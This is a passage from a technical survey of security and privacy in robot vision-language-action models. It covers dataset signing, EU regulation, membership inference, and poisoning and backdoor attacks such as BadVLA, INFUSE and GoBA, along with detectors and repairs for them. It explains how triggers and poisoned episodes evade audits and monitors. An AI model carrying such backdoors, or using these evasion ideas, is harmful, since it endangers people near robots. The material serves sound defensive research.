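The simplest tool for checking a file is a cryptographic hash, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly create a different file with the same checksum. A user compares the hash of the download with the one the publisher provides. This offers no protection if an attacker can replace both the file and the hash on the same web page, so the user should get the hash from a separate source.

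A name does not reliably identify a file's contents, because publishers can change what it refers to. Hugging Face's *lerobot/pi0*, a file listing from September 2025, shows that the 14 GB weights file had last changed a week earlier. Someone who downloaded "pi0" before that change could have different weights from someone who downloaded it after. To avoid this, users can pin a version by requesting a specific commit, which is a saved state of the repository. The commit's identifier is itself a hash, so it cannot later refer to different files.

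Pinning a software version also preserves any flaws in it. Hugging Face advises people who still need GR00T N1.5 to pin LeRobot 0.5.1, the last version listed as affected by CVE-2026-25874. They can keep using the old model but should not expose its server to an untrusted network.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature links a hash to a publisher. The publisher has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to everyone. For a dataset *D* with hash *H*(*D*), the two steps are

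$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}\left(k_{\text{private}}, H(D)\right), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}\left(k_{\text{public}}, H(D), \sigma\right) = \text{valid or invalid}$$

where *σ* is the signature. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. Changing a single joint angle in the dataset changes the hash and makes the signature invalid.

A signed training record extends this to the finished model. It lists the hashes of the datasets, base checkpoint, training code and resulting checkpoint. Whoever ran the training signs the list, or the computing service does so automatically.

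Suppose a university staff member poisons five demonstrations in a dataset of 500, and the university then signs the dataset. A company downloads it, verifies the signature, trains a model and signs an accurate training record. The signatures prove that the university's key signed exactly these 500 demonstrations and that the company's key signed a statement that it trained on them, but the model may still have a backdoor. The table compares this case with other ways the process could go wrong.

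| What goes wrong | Does the dataset's signature reveal it? | Does the training record reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider alters five demonstrations after the university signs | Yes | Yes, if someone compares the hashes |
| A staff member poisons five demonstrations before the university signs | No | No |
| A thief uses the university's key to sign an altered copy | No | Only if someone has the original hash |
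| The company secretly trains on a second dataset | No | Only if an independent service creates the record |

Finding the five poisoned demonstrations requires inspecting the data or testing the model. But once someone finds them, training records make it much easier to trace every checkpoint that used the dataset.

The labels on model-sharing sites also need careful reading. The pi0 listing marks the latest commit "verified", which refers to the commit's signature, and several files "Safe", which is the result of an automatic scan for malicious files. Neither label indicates how a robot behaves with the model installed.

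### What EU law requires

Three EU regulations cover parts of this problem, but most of the relevant duties did not yet apply to robots in December 2026.

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the only one of the three that names data poisoning. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pretrained components. Article 10 requires them to consider the origin of their training data when managing it. Under the act's product rules, AI in a machine generally counts as high-risk only if it serves a safety function and the law requires an outside body to assess it. A model that only decides how to pick up a cup may therefore fall outside these duties. Under the 2024 text, the duties apply to high-risk AI in machines from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay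 to as late as 2 August 2028, so manufacturers should check the current consolidated text for the date.

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Annex III requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, though the regulation doesn't mention poisoned data. The machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to that software. If a robot's safety depends on a checkpoint, a hash or signature for that checkpoint could help meet these requirements.

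The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most products with software or a network connection. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell these products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect programs and data against unauthorised changes, and list the software components. They must also exercise due diligence when using third-party components, including open-source ones. A company that sold a robot with LeRobot 0.5.1's vulnerable service running would probably break these rules.

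Part of that act has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must now send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A public demonstration like the one for LeRobot triggers this duty only if real attacks follow. Volunteers who share free software outside any commercial activity are exempt from the act, so a company that sells a robot containing their code must check that code itself.

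## What a trained robot model reveals about its contributors

Honest contributors to a robot dataset take a risk too. A recording of someone putting away cups also shows the kitchen, whatever is on the counter and anyone who walks past. If the contributor publishes it, anyone can watch it. If a company keeps it private but trains a model on it, the model's behaviour may still reveal that the company used it. These exposures need separate protections, because neither blurring faces in a published video nor keeping a dataset secret stops people from testing the model to find out whether it was trained on a recording.

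### What a recording shows

The DROID collectors recorded data in 52 buildings. *The Matrix* (2024), which reused the data to train a video generator, lists kitchens and bedrooms among the settings. Khazatsky and colleagues treated it as a mistake when an operator appeared on camera, and they designed their procedure to prevent it.

Volunteers may have no such procedure. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Community Datasets* encourages people to record "at home, at school, or anywhere" and makes uploading easy. Housemates and visitors may appear in these videos without knowing it. Professional datasets have the same problem. In *Removing personally identifiable information from camera streams*, Hugging Face user harsimratsandhawalia pointed out that a sample of the AgiBot robot dataset showed unblurred faces, including an operator's.

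Deleting the video would still leave the operator's habits of movement. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models*, asked ten people to move a virtual ring over a series of pegs, five times each. Their software learned each person's typical speed, hand orientation and force. It recognised operators from one second of movement (an average DROID episode lasts 17 seconds) with 70% accuracy, and with 81% accuracy on recordings from a surgical robot.

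*Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023) showed that individuals can be identified among more than 50,000 people by their head and hand movements. DROID's operators also used virtual-reality controllers, but the dataset contains only the commands for one arm, so people are probably harder to identify from it. Naming someone would also require another recording of their movements that is labeled with their name.

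### Testing a model for a particular recording

Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a particular record was in its training data. It works because models tend to perform better on examples they were trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, May 2026) is the first systematic study of these attacks on VLAs.

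They define membership at two levels. A single time step, made up of an image, an instruction and an action, is a member if the model trained on it. A whole trajectory is a member if the model trained on at least a chosen share of its steps, or on all of them in the strictest version.

The simplest test shows the model the recorded image and instruction, and compares its answer with the recorded action:

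$$s_t = -\left\| \hat{a}_t - a_t \right\|_1$$

Here *a*ₜ is the recorded action at step *t* and *â*ₜ is the model's action. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between their components. A perfect match scores zero, and larger errors give lower scores. The tester classifies the step as a member if its score is above a threshold. For a trajectory of *T* steps, the tester averages the scores.

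Another test ignores the recorded actions and measures how smoothly the model's own actions follow one another:

$$s_{\text{smooth}} = -\frac{\left\| \hat{a}_2 - \hat{a}_1 \right\|_2 + \left\| \hat{a}_3 - \hat{a}_2 \right\|_2 + \dots + \left\| \hat{a}_T - \hat{a}_{T-1} \right\|_2}{T-1}$$

This time the bars give the straight-line distance between two actions. The idea is that a model's actions change less from step to step when it reproduces familiar demonstrations. A related test, curvature, measures how abruptly those changes vary.

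Peng and colleagues call these tests "black-box" because they use only the model's actions, not its internal probabilities. But the tester has to feed the original images into the model, so someone who only watches a robot at work could not run them. Feeding in images is easy with open weights and harder with a robot bought from a shop. A separate test, based on OpenVLA's confidence in its answers, also depended on the instruction: the AUROC for telling members from non-members was 0.84 with the original instruction and 0.50, no better than guessing, with a generic question.

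### Results on three models

The team fine-tuned OpenVLA, pi-0-FAST and pi-0.5 on half the demonstrations in each of the four LIBERO suites and held out the other half as non-members. They tested 10,000 steps and 100 trajectories from each half. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over the suites.

| Test | Needs the recorded actions? | OpenVLA | Pi-0-FAST | Pi-0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action error, one step | Yes | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
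| Action error, whole trajectory | Yes | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Smoothness, whole trajectory | No | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Curvature, whole trajectory | No | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Anyone who holds a complete recording can test very effectively whether any of the three models was trained on it. With motion data alone, the test is near-perfect on OpenVLA but weak on the two newer models, so the OpenVLA result does not apply to vision-language-action models in general.

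The scores seem to come from training, not from an accidental difference between the two halves. On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA's single-step AUROC was 0.50 before fine-tuning, 0.80 after 1,000 steps and 0.91 after 3,000. Changing the number of bins for the action tokens made little difference to the action-error test.

A test with a high AUROC can still produce many false accusations. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the single-step action error correctly flagged 70% of OpenVLA's members. If someone checked one step from each of 1,000 recordings, of which a company had used ten, the test would correctly flag about seven and wrongly flag about ten. Testing whole trajectories is much more reliable, but with only 100 non-members per suite, even a perfect result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

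The study covers only fine-tuned models, because training base models would have cost too much. The LIBERO-Spatial run drew 3.2 million single-step examples from 216 demonstrations, or about 15,000 from each. A recording in a pool of 970,000 might be much harder to detect, although OpenVLA's developers trained on their full set 27 times.

### Why longer recordings give more evidence

One step can mislead. The model may predict an unfamiliar action well because the movement is obvious, or a familiar one badly because the image is unclear. Averaging over many steps cancels out much of this noise. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the steps are independent, then

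$$\text{AUROC}_T = \Phi\left(\sqrt{T} \times \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_1)\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. A weak test with an AUROC of 0.60 on one step would reach 0.90 on 25 steps. Real steps are not independent, since neighbouring images are nearly identical, so a real recording would need more of them.

Averaging also can't correct an error that affects a whole trajectory. It gave no improvement on pi-0-FAST, because between 1% and 4% of the member trajectories (those in the training data) in each suite scored below almost all the non-members.

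The order of steps in a trajectory can help reveal whether a model was trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues, 2021) tested an attack on models that learned simulated movement tasks from rewards. The attack was more than 84% accurate on single trajectories and more than 97% accurate on groups of them. It did worse when it was trained on trajectories whose steps were no longer in their original sequence.

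### What the defences cost

Peng and colleagues tried five ways to hide which examples were in OpenVLA's training data, using LIBERO-Spatial, where the undefended model succeeded in about 70% of trials. Adding random noise to the actions or rounding them reduced the leak but sharply reduced task success, because the robot needs the same fine detail that the membership test uses. Randomly altering the camera images reduced task success similarly.

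Two methods did better. Choosing action tokens partly at random lowered the AUROC to 0.85 and kept success at 72% to 74%. Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network while it runs, lowered the AUROC to 0.72 with 67.2% success. Stronger dropout hurt the robot's performance more.

Even 0.72 may offer little protection if it applies to single steps, as the team's other measurements on this suite do. By the formula above, combining 16 independent steps would bring it back to 0.99. Someone with the weights could also remove the dropout or run the model repeatedly and average the answers. Stopping training early has its own drawbacks, since after 1,000 training steps OpenVLA succeeded in only 60% of trials and had already leaked a good deal.

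Gong and colleagues list federated training among the few privacy measures for these models. It keeps recordings on each user's device and shares only the resulting model updates, so a central collector doesn't receive the videos. But the finished model has still learned from them, so a membership test might work.

### Models that learn one person's preferences

A personalised robot can reveal something about its owner even to a person who has no recordings. Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, point out that anyone who can run a model fine-tuned to one person can infer that person's preferences by watching what it does. For example, if the robot always leaves out pork, a guest or the next owner can draw conclusions about the person it was trained for. This follows from the purpose of personalisation, so it hardly needs an experiment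 to confirm it. Gong and colleagues cite TidyBot, a household robot that uses a few examples to learn where its owner likes to keep things.

Christie and colleagues propose locking the preferences behind a key, such as a password. Their software turns the key into numbers that rescale one or more of the network's internal layers. They train the network to follow the user's preferences with the right key and to behave generically with any other, even one that differs by a single bit.

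In a test of the method, 12 people each chose a password and ordered a sandwich for a robot arm to assemble. The method leaked fewer orders to the wrong keys than two simpler designs did, but the difference was statistically significant against only one of them. In simulation, a single network served about 16 users before its performance declined. The networks were tiny compared with a VLA.

The lock is also weaker than encryption. The sandwich study used 32-bit keys, which have about 4.3 billion possible values. Someone who had the weights and could test a million keys a second would try them all in about 72 minutes. Two of the simulations used 128-bit keys, which would rule out trying every key but not searching directly for the hidden layer settings.

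*Agentic Surgical AI* (Zhan and Moore, 2025) tested for a similar leak in a model that predicts surgeons' next movements. Giving the model a description of each surgeon's identity and skill raised its accuracy from 82.4% to 83.9% and the AUROC of a membership attack from 0.47 to 1.00. This is weak evidence of a danger to individual surgeons, because the attack only distinguished the model's internal representations of real surgeons from artificial ones and did not identify anyone.

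### When membership matters

When a model is trained on a public dataset, that fact is rarely secret. OpenVLA's developers published the list of datasets they used, and anyone who wants to see a kitchen recorded in DROID can download the video.

The inference matters more when a company fine-tunes a model on recordings from private homes or hospital wards. If a rehabilitation clinic trained a robot only on its own patients, a match would show that the person in the recording was a patient there. The tester would first need the recording, for example from a leak or a former employee, and the recording itself might already reveal that. The test doesn't reconstruct a room or a face from the weights. It would be far more intrusive if it worked with new photographs of the same room, but Peng and colleagues tested only the original images.

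For now, leaked or carelessly published recordings are a greater threat to most contributors than membership inference. For people who sell or share their robots, personalised models are a more practical concern than either.

### Using the test to protect contributors

The same test can help a contributor who suspects that a company used their data without permission. The contributor already has the images, instructions and actions that the strongest tests require. Peng and colleagues suggest this use.

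A match would justify asking questions, but it would not be proof. The company might have trained on a converted copy that someone else uploaded, or on very similar recordings from the same table. The contributor would also need access to the model and, to set a fair threshold, some comparable recordings that the company could not have used. An honest, signed training record would settle the matter more directly, if the company kept one.

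Dataset owners can also prepare for a dispute by marking their data before release. *VICTOR* (2025) alters a small fraction of the videos in a video-recognition dataset so that models trained on them behave measurably differently, and aims to do so without planting a harmful backdoor. *State Backdoor* proposes using its own attack to mark robot data, so that a particular arm pose would reveal that a model was trained on the dataset. This would help the owner, but every robot running the model would have a hidden response to that pose.

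### Consent in the HABIT dataset

*HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of people and robots working together, is an example of documented consent. All 10,563 episodes have a person in view. The roughly ten participants were employees who signed a consent form stating what the five cameras would record, that the videos would be public and free for others to redistribute, and that refusing would not affect their jobs. The team recorded no sound.

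The form allowed the team to publish identifiable faces, but the team blurred them. When they retrained pi-0.5 on the blurred videos, its success rate on each of six tasks was either the same or higher by one trial in 20. Bodies, clothing and gestures remain visible, so a colleague could probably still recognise someone.

HABIT's arrangements would be harder to apply in a home. Its participants were trained staff in one workspace, but a volunteer's kitchen may contain children or visitors who have not signed a consent form. Employees may also find it hard to refuse their employer, whatever the terms of the form. HABIT's ethics review was internal.

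Participants can withdraw at any time. If someone withdraws after publication, the team has 14 business days to remove their episodes from the copies it controls, and it excludes those episodes from its own future training. The consent form warns that nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded. The published procedure does not mention models already trained on the episodes. Deleting the videos does not change those models, so a membership test could still indicate years later that the person's episodes were in the training data.

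## Finding and removing poisoned data and backdoors

A user can look for an attack in the demonstrations before training, in the weights of a finished model, or in the robot's behaviour while it works. Monitors that run alongside the model have the strongest published results, but most of them look for a trigger in the camera image. They would probably miss the unusual word that Bühler and Schutera used to disable a robot arm.

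### The odds of an audit

A signature can show who published a dataset but not whether its demonstrations are harmful, so somebody has to inspect them. Suppose an attacker has poisoned *n* of the *N* episodes in a dataset, and an auditor watches *m* episodes chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned episode is

$$P = 1 - \frac{N-m}{N} \times \frac{N-m-1}{N-1} \times \dots \times \frac{N-m-n+1}{N-n+1}$$

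The product has *n* factors, one for each poisoned episode that the auditor has to miss. The table applies the formula to Bühler and Schutera's training set and to the community pool used to train SmolVLA.

| What the auditor samples | Poisoned | Inspected | Chance of including a poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 323 training episodes | 3 | 32 | 27% |
| 22,900 community episodes | 229 (1%) | 300 | 95% |
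| 22,900 community episodes | 3 | 300 | 4% |
| 481 whole datasets | 1 | 50 | 10% |
| 481 whole datasets | 5 | 50 | 42% |

A random audit works well if the attacker has to poison a fixed share of the data, but badly if a handful of episodes is enough. An auditor would have to watch about 14,500 of 22,900 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of three poisoned ones. At 15 seconds each, that is about 60 hours of video, which is tedious but feasible for a company training a base model.

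If one dataset is poisoned throughout, an auditor who watches one episode from each of the 481 datasets is certain to see a poisoned episode, while one who watches 50 datasets in full would usually miss the poisoned dataset. An attacker could respond by hiding a few poisoned episodes in a large, otherwise clean dataset.

These odds cover only whether the sample includes a poisoned episode, which the auditor must still recognise. If the auditor recognises one poisoned episode in five, the 95% chance in the table falls to about a 45% chance of detecting the poisoning.

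### Automatic checks on every episode

A program can check every episode in the pool rather than a sample. Each poisoned episode in the SmolVLA experiment repeated one still image and one fixed joint command for its full length. A simple script could flag any episode in which the image never changes, or in which the commands would move the arm to a new posture but the recorded scene stays still. A list of rare words in the instructions would also have exposed the trigger. Bühler and Schutera leave such audits to future work, and ask how few poisoned episodes an auditor could still detect.

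More careful attackers would pass these checks. Huang, Chen and colleagues recorded their five poisoned demonstrations by performing the attacker's task in the simulator. They confirmed that each attempt succeeded, replayed the actions independently, and checked that images and actions lined up. The recordings therefore contain real movement and consistent data. They might still fail a filter that compares the instruction with the video, such as MolmoAct2's learned quality score, because the robot doesn't follow the instruction. But that filter sampled only three episodes per dataset.

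Some methods learn what normal behaviour looks like and flag departures from it. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) presents FIDeL, which stores representations of expert demonstrations and measures how far each new observation lies from them. The paper also introduces BotFails, a test set of robot failures recorded with LeRobot. Because FIDeL uses the expert demonstrations to define normal behaviour, it would treat poisoned behaviour as normal if those demonstrations came from a poisoned dataset. It makes more sense to use it to compare community uploads with a small set of trusted recordings.

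**High training loss.** A model's errors can also point to bad data. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted 60 bad demonstrations in a simulated dataset and ranked all the demonstrations by a score based on the model's loss. The top 60 were exactly the planted ones, though the researchers knew how many to look for. A backdoor may also be harder to find this way. Bad demonstrations without a trigger contradict good ones recorded in similar situations, so a model can't easily fit both. With a trigger, the model can distinguish the two kinds and fit both well, so the poisoned ones may not stand out.

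**Harmful influence.** A more direct approach estimates what each demonstration does to the robot's success. In Agia, Sinha and colleagues' *CUPID* (2025), the user first runs the trained model several times and records which runs succeed. The score of a demonstration *ξ* is then, in condensed notation,

$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{q}\left(\frac{R_1}{H}\,I_1(\xi) + \frac{R_2}{H}\,I_2(\xi) + \dots + \frac{R_q}{H}\,I_q(\xi)\right)$$

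where *q* is the number of runs, *H* is the number of steps in each, and *R* is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. *I*ᵢ(*ξ*) estimates how much extra weight on the demonstration in training would have made the model favour the actions it took in run *i*. The software computes this from gradients, without retraining the model. A demonstration that mostly encouraged the actions in failed runs gets a negative score, and the user can remove it. On RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark, models trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, chosen this way, matched the best published results.

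Agia and colleagues developed CUPID for demonstrations of mixed quality, not for sabotage. If the trigger never appears in the test runs, a poisoned demonstration has little influence on them and may look harmless. The method could be more useful after an incident. If a robot failed whenever a certain mug was on the table, a user could score the demonstrations against those failed runs to look for the ones that caused the failures. A person would need to check the results, because *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports that influence scores are noisy when applied naively to robot data. Its method reduces the noise by scoring each recorded step by its largest influence on any single validation step, instead of its average influence across them.

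### Removing bad demonstrations from a trained model

Once the bad demonstrations are identified, the safest remedy is to delete them and retrain from a checkpoint trained without them. This is practical for task fine-tuning, but retraining a base model such as OpenVLA would take another 21,500 GPU-hours, so researchers have looked for ways to edit the existing weights instead.

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared retraining a model with editing it, using a real arm that moved a cup. Thirty of their 130 demonstrations taught the arm to release the cup in the wrong place and knock it over. A small model retrained without those 30 succeeded in all 20 trials. The best editing method, which pushed the model towards the correct action at the points where good and bad demonstrations diverged, succeeded in 18.

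The edit nearly matched retraining by that measure, but it closed only about 25% of the gap between the faulty model's actions and those of retrained models. A membership test also identified the 30 deleted demonstrations perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.64 for models that had never seen them. Another method, which raised the loss on the bad demonstrations, made the robot's actions less like a retrained model's, nearly tripling the gap at its highest setting.

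An experiment with Pi-0.5 also gave reason for caution about using clean fine-tuning as a remedy. After a little more training on the 100 good demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, but its predicted actions had moved less than 5% of the way towards those of a retrained model.

The same lesson probably applies to backdoors, although neither case involved one. A backdoored robot already does well in ordinary trials, so success in those trials cannot show that an edit has removed the hidden behaviour. The user would have to test the edited model with the trigger.

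### Repairing a downloaded checkpoint

Someone who downloads a checkpoint usually has no list of bad demonstrations and may not know whether the model has a backdoor. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared their own defence with two general methods of repairing the weights.

One of the two, weight auditing, compares each part of the model with a clean base checkpoint and resets the 20% that changed most. It had almost no effect on BadVLA. Against INFUSE, the backdoor designed to survive clean fine-tuning, the trigger still eliminated 60% of the robot's normal success on average, and between 21% and 99% depending on the LIBERO suite. The method also needs a clean base checkpoint, which a victim of INFUSE may not have because the attacker publishes the base checkpoint.

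The other repair, fine-pruning, removes parts of the network that look suspicious. On LIBERO-Spatial it left a model that failed all 500 ordinary trials.

Editing only one part of a model may fail to remove a backdoor, because the backdoor can depend on several parts at once. *VLA-Forget* (2026) warns that editing only the image encoder may stop the model from recognising the trigger but leave its tendency towards the harmful action, while editing only the language model may leave a harmful visual shortcut in place. Its method edits both, along with the projector between them. However, the user has to specify the behaviour to remove, which is impossible if the backdoor is unknown.

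**Purification with a known trigger.** *TMT* (2026), published in October, describes a repair that works much better when the user already knows the trigger. The user makes two copies of the backdoored model, freezes one as the teacher and trains the other as the student. The software sets up each scene twice, with and without the trigger. The teacher sees only the version without it, and its actions control the robot in both. The student then learns to give the teacher's answer in either case:

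$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| \pi_{\text{student}}(o, l) - \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o, l) \right\|^2 + \left\| \pi_{\text{student}}(\tilde{o}, l) - \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o, l) \right\|^2$$

where *o* is the observation without the trigger, *õ* is the matching one with it, *l* is the instruction and *π* is the action that a model chooses. The first term preserves normal behaviour and the second replaces the backdoor's response. No clean reference model is necessary, because a backdoored model behaves correctly until it meets its trigger.

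Preliminary tests on LIBERO-10 covered three attacks. BadVLA makes the robot fail, and GoBA uses a physical object to redirect it to another goal. DropVLA (formerly TabVLA) opens the gripper when a word and a visual mark appear together.

| Attack | Success without the trigger, before and after repair | Success with the trigger, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% → 91.8% | 0.0% → 92.2% |
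| GoBA | 95.0% → 94.6% | 0.4% → 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% → 94.4% | 0.0% → 95.5% |

These are the best repair results so far, with almost no loss of normal performance. But the training used the same triggers as the test, so the results do not show whether the repair would remove a second, undiscovered backdoor.

### Erasing the trigger from the camera image

Several defences leave the model's weights unchanged and try to stop the trigger from reaching the model. Degrading the whole image doesn't work. Fu and colleagues tried heavy JPEG compression and random noise against BadVLA and INFUSE, and the robot still failed every triggered trial. A defence has to find the trigger and remove it without damaging the rest of the image.

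**Bera.** In February 2026, Li, Fu and colleagues, in *When Attention Betrays*, presented a method called Bera that does this by reconstructing part of the image. They observed that a backdoored model's early layers process an image much as usual, but its later layers shift their attention from the task to the trigger. Bera looks for image patches that are unusual in two ways. It first measures how far each patch's representation *b* lies from those in successful clean episodes:

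$$s = (b - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(b - \mu)$$

Here *μ* is the average clean representation, and Σ measures how much clean representations vary in each direction. A given distance counts for more in a direction where clean patches hardly vary. Bera then checks whether the patch attracts unusual attention in the later layers. If both tests flag a patch, Bera masks it, and a small decoder fills the gap using the rest of the image before the robot's model receives it.

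Li, Fu and colleagues tested Bera on four real-robot tasks, such as grasping a can and shaking hands, with 30 trials per task and model. Their attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the robot performs the attacker's unsafe action. The averages over the four tasks are:

| Model | Attack success, before and after | Clean success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% → 5% | 83% → 80% |
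| DexGraspVLA | 93% → 8% | 88% → 86% |

Preventing the unsafe action did not always allow the robot to complete its intended task. With the trigger present, DexGraspVLA completed that task in 74% of trials under Bera, well below its normal rate. A trigger that blended into the scene was also harder to remove than an artificial pattern, and an attacker who wants to escape notice would probably choose an ordinary object.

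Bera needs clean episodes to define what is normal, but it does not need an example of the trigger. The tests poisoned 30% of the training data, far more than most other attacks use, and the main trigger covered 10% of the camera's view. The published results do not include a false-alarm rate or how much time the reconstruction adds.

### TrustVLA's search for a small controlling region

TrustVLA, from July 2026, adds a causal test. It first checks whether the model's internal state looks abnormal. If so, it searches for a small image region whose removal makes the state normal again.

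The method reads an uncertainty value for each image patch at every layer. It passes the patch's internal representation through the language model's output layer, which gives a score *z* for each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary. The uncertainty is

$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{V}{E + 2V}, \qquad E = e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_V}$$

High scores make *E* large and the uncertainty small. The uncertainty varies from patch to patch in an ordinary scene, but the trigger made it nearly uniform across the image in the backdoored models that Fu and colleagues studied. TrustVLA combines this uniformity with several other signs in a risk score *R*, and sets the alarm threshold *τ* slightly above the highest values of *R* normally seen in clean runs.

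After an alarm, the software picks out patches that gain attention in the later layers and covers small groups of them in turn. It accepts a group *S* as the likely trigger only if covering it brings the score back to normal:

$$R(\text{image with } S \text{ covered}) \leq \tau$$

It then fills in that region from its surroundings and lets the robot continue. The region can cover at most 16 patches, about 6% of the image. If no group of patches passes the test, the system reports a problem and does not attempt a recovery.

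Fu and colleagues tested OpenVLA on the four LIBERO suites, running 500 clean and 500 triggered trials for each attack on each suite. In the table, residual attack success is how much the trigger still lowers the robot's success rate, as a share of its success rate without the trigger.

| | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered trials detected | 99.5% | 100% |
| False alarms in clean trials | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 |
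| Clean success, without and with TrustVLA | 97.1% / 97.0% | 96.0% / 95.7% |
| Triggered success with TrustVLA | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Residual attack success | 7.0% | 2.2% |

TrustVLA added a small delay. It took 6 to 21 milliseconds in clean runs and an average of 16 to 50 milliseconds when the trigger was present, compared with a little over 100 milliseconds for each call to the robot's model.

Recovery was less reliable on a real arm running pi-0.5. In a task with strawberries, the trigger cut success from 17 of 30 trials to 1, and TrustVLA restored it to 15. In a block-stacking task, the trigger cut success from 28 to 1, and TrustVLA restored it to 24.

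A user also needs enough clean data to set the threshold well. In simulations by Fu and colleagues, the false-alarm rate was 17% when the threshold was calibrated on five clean samples and 2.5% when it was calibrated on 40. They also trained two versions of the BadVLA attack to imitate clean internal states, and TrustVLA still detected all 50 triggered trials of each. This is encouraging, but it is a small test against an attacker who knows the defence.

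The method does not cover word triggers, filters applied to the whole image, or triggers that cannot be separated from the objects in the task.

### Detecting attacks on unfamiliar tasks

A monitor trained on a few tasks may mistake any new task for an attack. TMT's detector tries to avoid this with two scores. One measures how unusual the representations entering the model's backbone are, given those from the previous call to the model. The other measures how those representations change between neighbouring layers. If *H*ₗ is the representation at layer *l*, a small network learns from trigger-free runs to predict the change

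$$\Delta_l = \frac{H_{l+1} - H_l}{\sigma_l}$$

where *σ*ₗ is the normal size of the change at that layer. A large prediction error suggests that the model is processing the scene in an unusual way. Either score can set off the alarm. The detector needs access to the model's internal representations and trusted runs without a trigger, but no example or description of the trigger.

For the main test, the researchers fitted the detector on three LIBERO-10 tasks and evaluated it on the other seven. They also ran TrustVLA under the same conditions, with OpenVLA-OFT as the robot model.

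| Attack | TMT: detected / false alarms | TrustVLA: detected / false alarms | TMT's average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 100% / 0.6% | None |
| GoBA | 83.4% / 8.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.3 calls |
| DropVLA | 73.6% / 0% | 0.4% / 0.4% | 5.7 calls |

TrustVLA's excellent results on BadVLA therefore do not extend to other kinds of attack. Even after calibration on all the tasks, it detected only 19% of GoBA's triggered runs, so the unfamiliar tasks are not the main reason. GoBA's trigger is also the object that the robot picks up, which may violate TrustVLA's assumption that the trigger is separate from the task. TMT's creators had less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

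TMT's figures for unfamiliar tasks depend on the detector having already observed a suspicious run on a familiar task, which it used to choose which pair of layers to watch. The score based on layer changes then accounted for nearly all the detections. The other score, which needs no earlier incident, detected only 0.6% of GoBA's triggered runs and 15.2% of DropVLA's on unfamiliar tasks. A new robot that met its first trigger during an unfamiliar task would therefore have much weaker protection than the table suggests. The researchers also describe the comparison as post hoc, so they may have made some choices after seeing the results.

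When the detector had seen trigger-free runs of every task, it detected 95% to 100% of the attacks with a false alarm rate of at most 1.6%. In a small test with a real WidowX arm running pi-0.5, it detected every GoBA attack on two unfamiliar tasks without a false alarm. A simpler anomaly detector, which learned only from the robot's joint states and similar readings, did equally well in this test.

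False alarms matter because triggers are rare. If one run in 1,000 contained GoBA's trigger, TMT's rates would produce about 100 false alarms for every real detection. The monitor would be usable only if responding to an alarm took little time and effort, such as pausing the run and checking again.

An alarm that takes 5.7 calls to go off may also come too late. OpenVLA-OFT produces 8 steps per call in simulation, so 5.7 calls correspond to about 45 steps, or three seconds at DROID's rate of 15 steps per second. The DropVLA attack opens the gripper, so a robot could drop a knife well before the alarm.

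### Triggers in the instruction

Filtering images does not remove a trigger word from the instruction. *AttackVLA*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues, tested several ways of screening or changing the instruction against the BackdoorVLA attack on OpenVLA. The trigger combined a word with a visible object. The attack counted as successful if the robot carried out the attacker's full sequence of actions.

| Defence | Attack success |
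|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Small random changes to the instruction | 75.6% |
| Random noise in the image | 75.6% |
| A language model that looks for trigger words | 54.7% |
| A protective sentence added to the instruction | 0% |

The protective sentence appeared to stop every attack, but the robot also failed every clean trial, much as OpenVLA-OFT did when Karne and Balaji added a reason to its instructions. Screening the text with a language model helped somewhat, but more than half the attacks still worked. Combining the image noise with the text defences was no better.

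A simpler defense, for users who control the instructions, is to limit the robot to a list of approved commands. A warehouse robot that accepts only ten commands, for example, would not act on an odd word from a visitor. This would have blocked the SmolVLA attack, provided that somebody had first tested the approved commands on the robot. It is much less practical for a household robot that has to understand ordinary speech, and it does not stop visual triggers.

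### Checking a planner's steps in context

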